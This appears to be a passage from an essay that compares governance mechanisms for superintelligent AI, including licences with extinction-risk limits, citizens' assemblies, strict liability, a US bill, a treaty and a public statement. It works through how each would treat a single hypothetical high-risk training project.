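| Licence with a legal risk limit | One country's voters, through their legislature | The highest acceptable risk, which a regulator applies to each project | The regulator withdraws a licence, or the legislature changes the limit |
| Citizens' assembly | A random sample of one country or of the world | What to recommend after hearing the evidence | Organisers hold another assembly |
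| Strict liability with insurance | Courts, insurers and injured people who sue | How much a company pays for harm | The legislature or the courts change the rules |
| Sanders's bill | American voters, through Congress | A permanent ban on superintelligence and permits for other advanced AI | Congress amends or repeals the law |
| Treaty | Member governments, chiefly the United States and China | How much computing power developers may use and what research they may do | The governing council changes the limits |
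| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientists and the public | When to lift a prohibition | Not specified |

Withdrawing a licence or lowering a limit helps only while people can still switch the system off, so the important decisions have to come before training a dangerous system as well as before releasing it.

### One project and three numbers

Suppose that under a licensing law, a regulator applies a limit of 0.1% to the risk of extinction. A developer wants to train a superintelligent system and estimates the risk at 10%, while outside forecasters put it at 2%. The regulator would refuse a license without having to work out who was right, because the estimates are 100 and 20 times the limit. The developer would then have to make the system safer or show that both estimates were far too high.

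A regulator would need very strong evidence to approve the project despite the developer's estimate of the risk. Even if it thought the project would be perfectly safe if the estimate was wrong, it would have to be at least 99% sure that the estimate was wrong. Testing could hardly provide such confidence. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent trials without a failure, and harmless laboratory trials might not resemble the real danger.

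The limit itself would also need defending. A 0.1% risk of extinction means eight million deaths on average. Häggström warned that small risks from separate releases add up, so the legislature would have to set a limit for all projects together.

A citizens' assembly could question the developer and the forecasters, then consider whether 0.1% was the right limit. If its members preferred 2%, the legislature would have to change the law, and the developer's own estimate would still exceed the limit. Sanders's bill would prohibit the project whichever estimate was right. The treaty would also prohibit it if training took more than 10^24 operations, as it almost certainly would. Under the Statement, the prohibition would remain because scientists plainly didn't agree that the system was safe, so nobody would need to ask the public yet.

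Strict liability would be the exception, because the developer could start training as soon as it had bought insurance. Its insurer would have a financial reason to prevent every accident except one that killed everyone, since nobody would be left to make a claim.

Suppose that years of research persuade everyone that the risk is only 0.08%. The regulator could issue a licence, although most of the people still at risk would live in other countries. Sanders's ban would apply until Congress repealed it, and the treaty's limits would apply until the United States and China agreed to relax them. Under the Statement, the developer would still need the public's support. People might believe the new estimate and refuse anyway, since a 0.08% risk still means more than six million deaths on average, for a technology that many of them never wanted.
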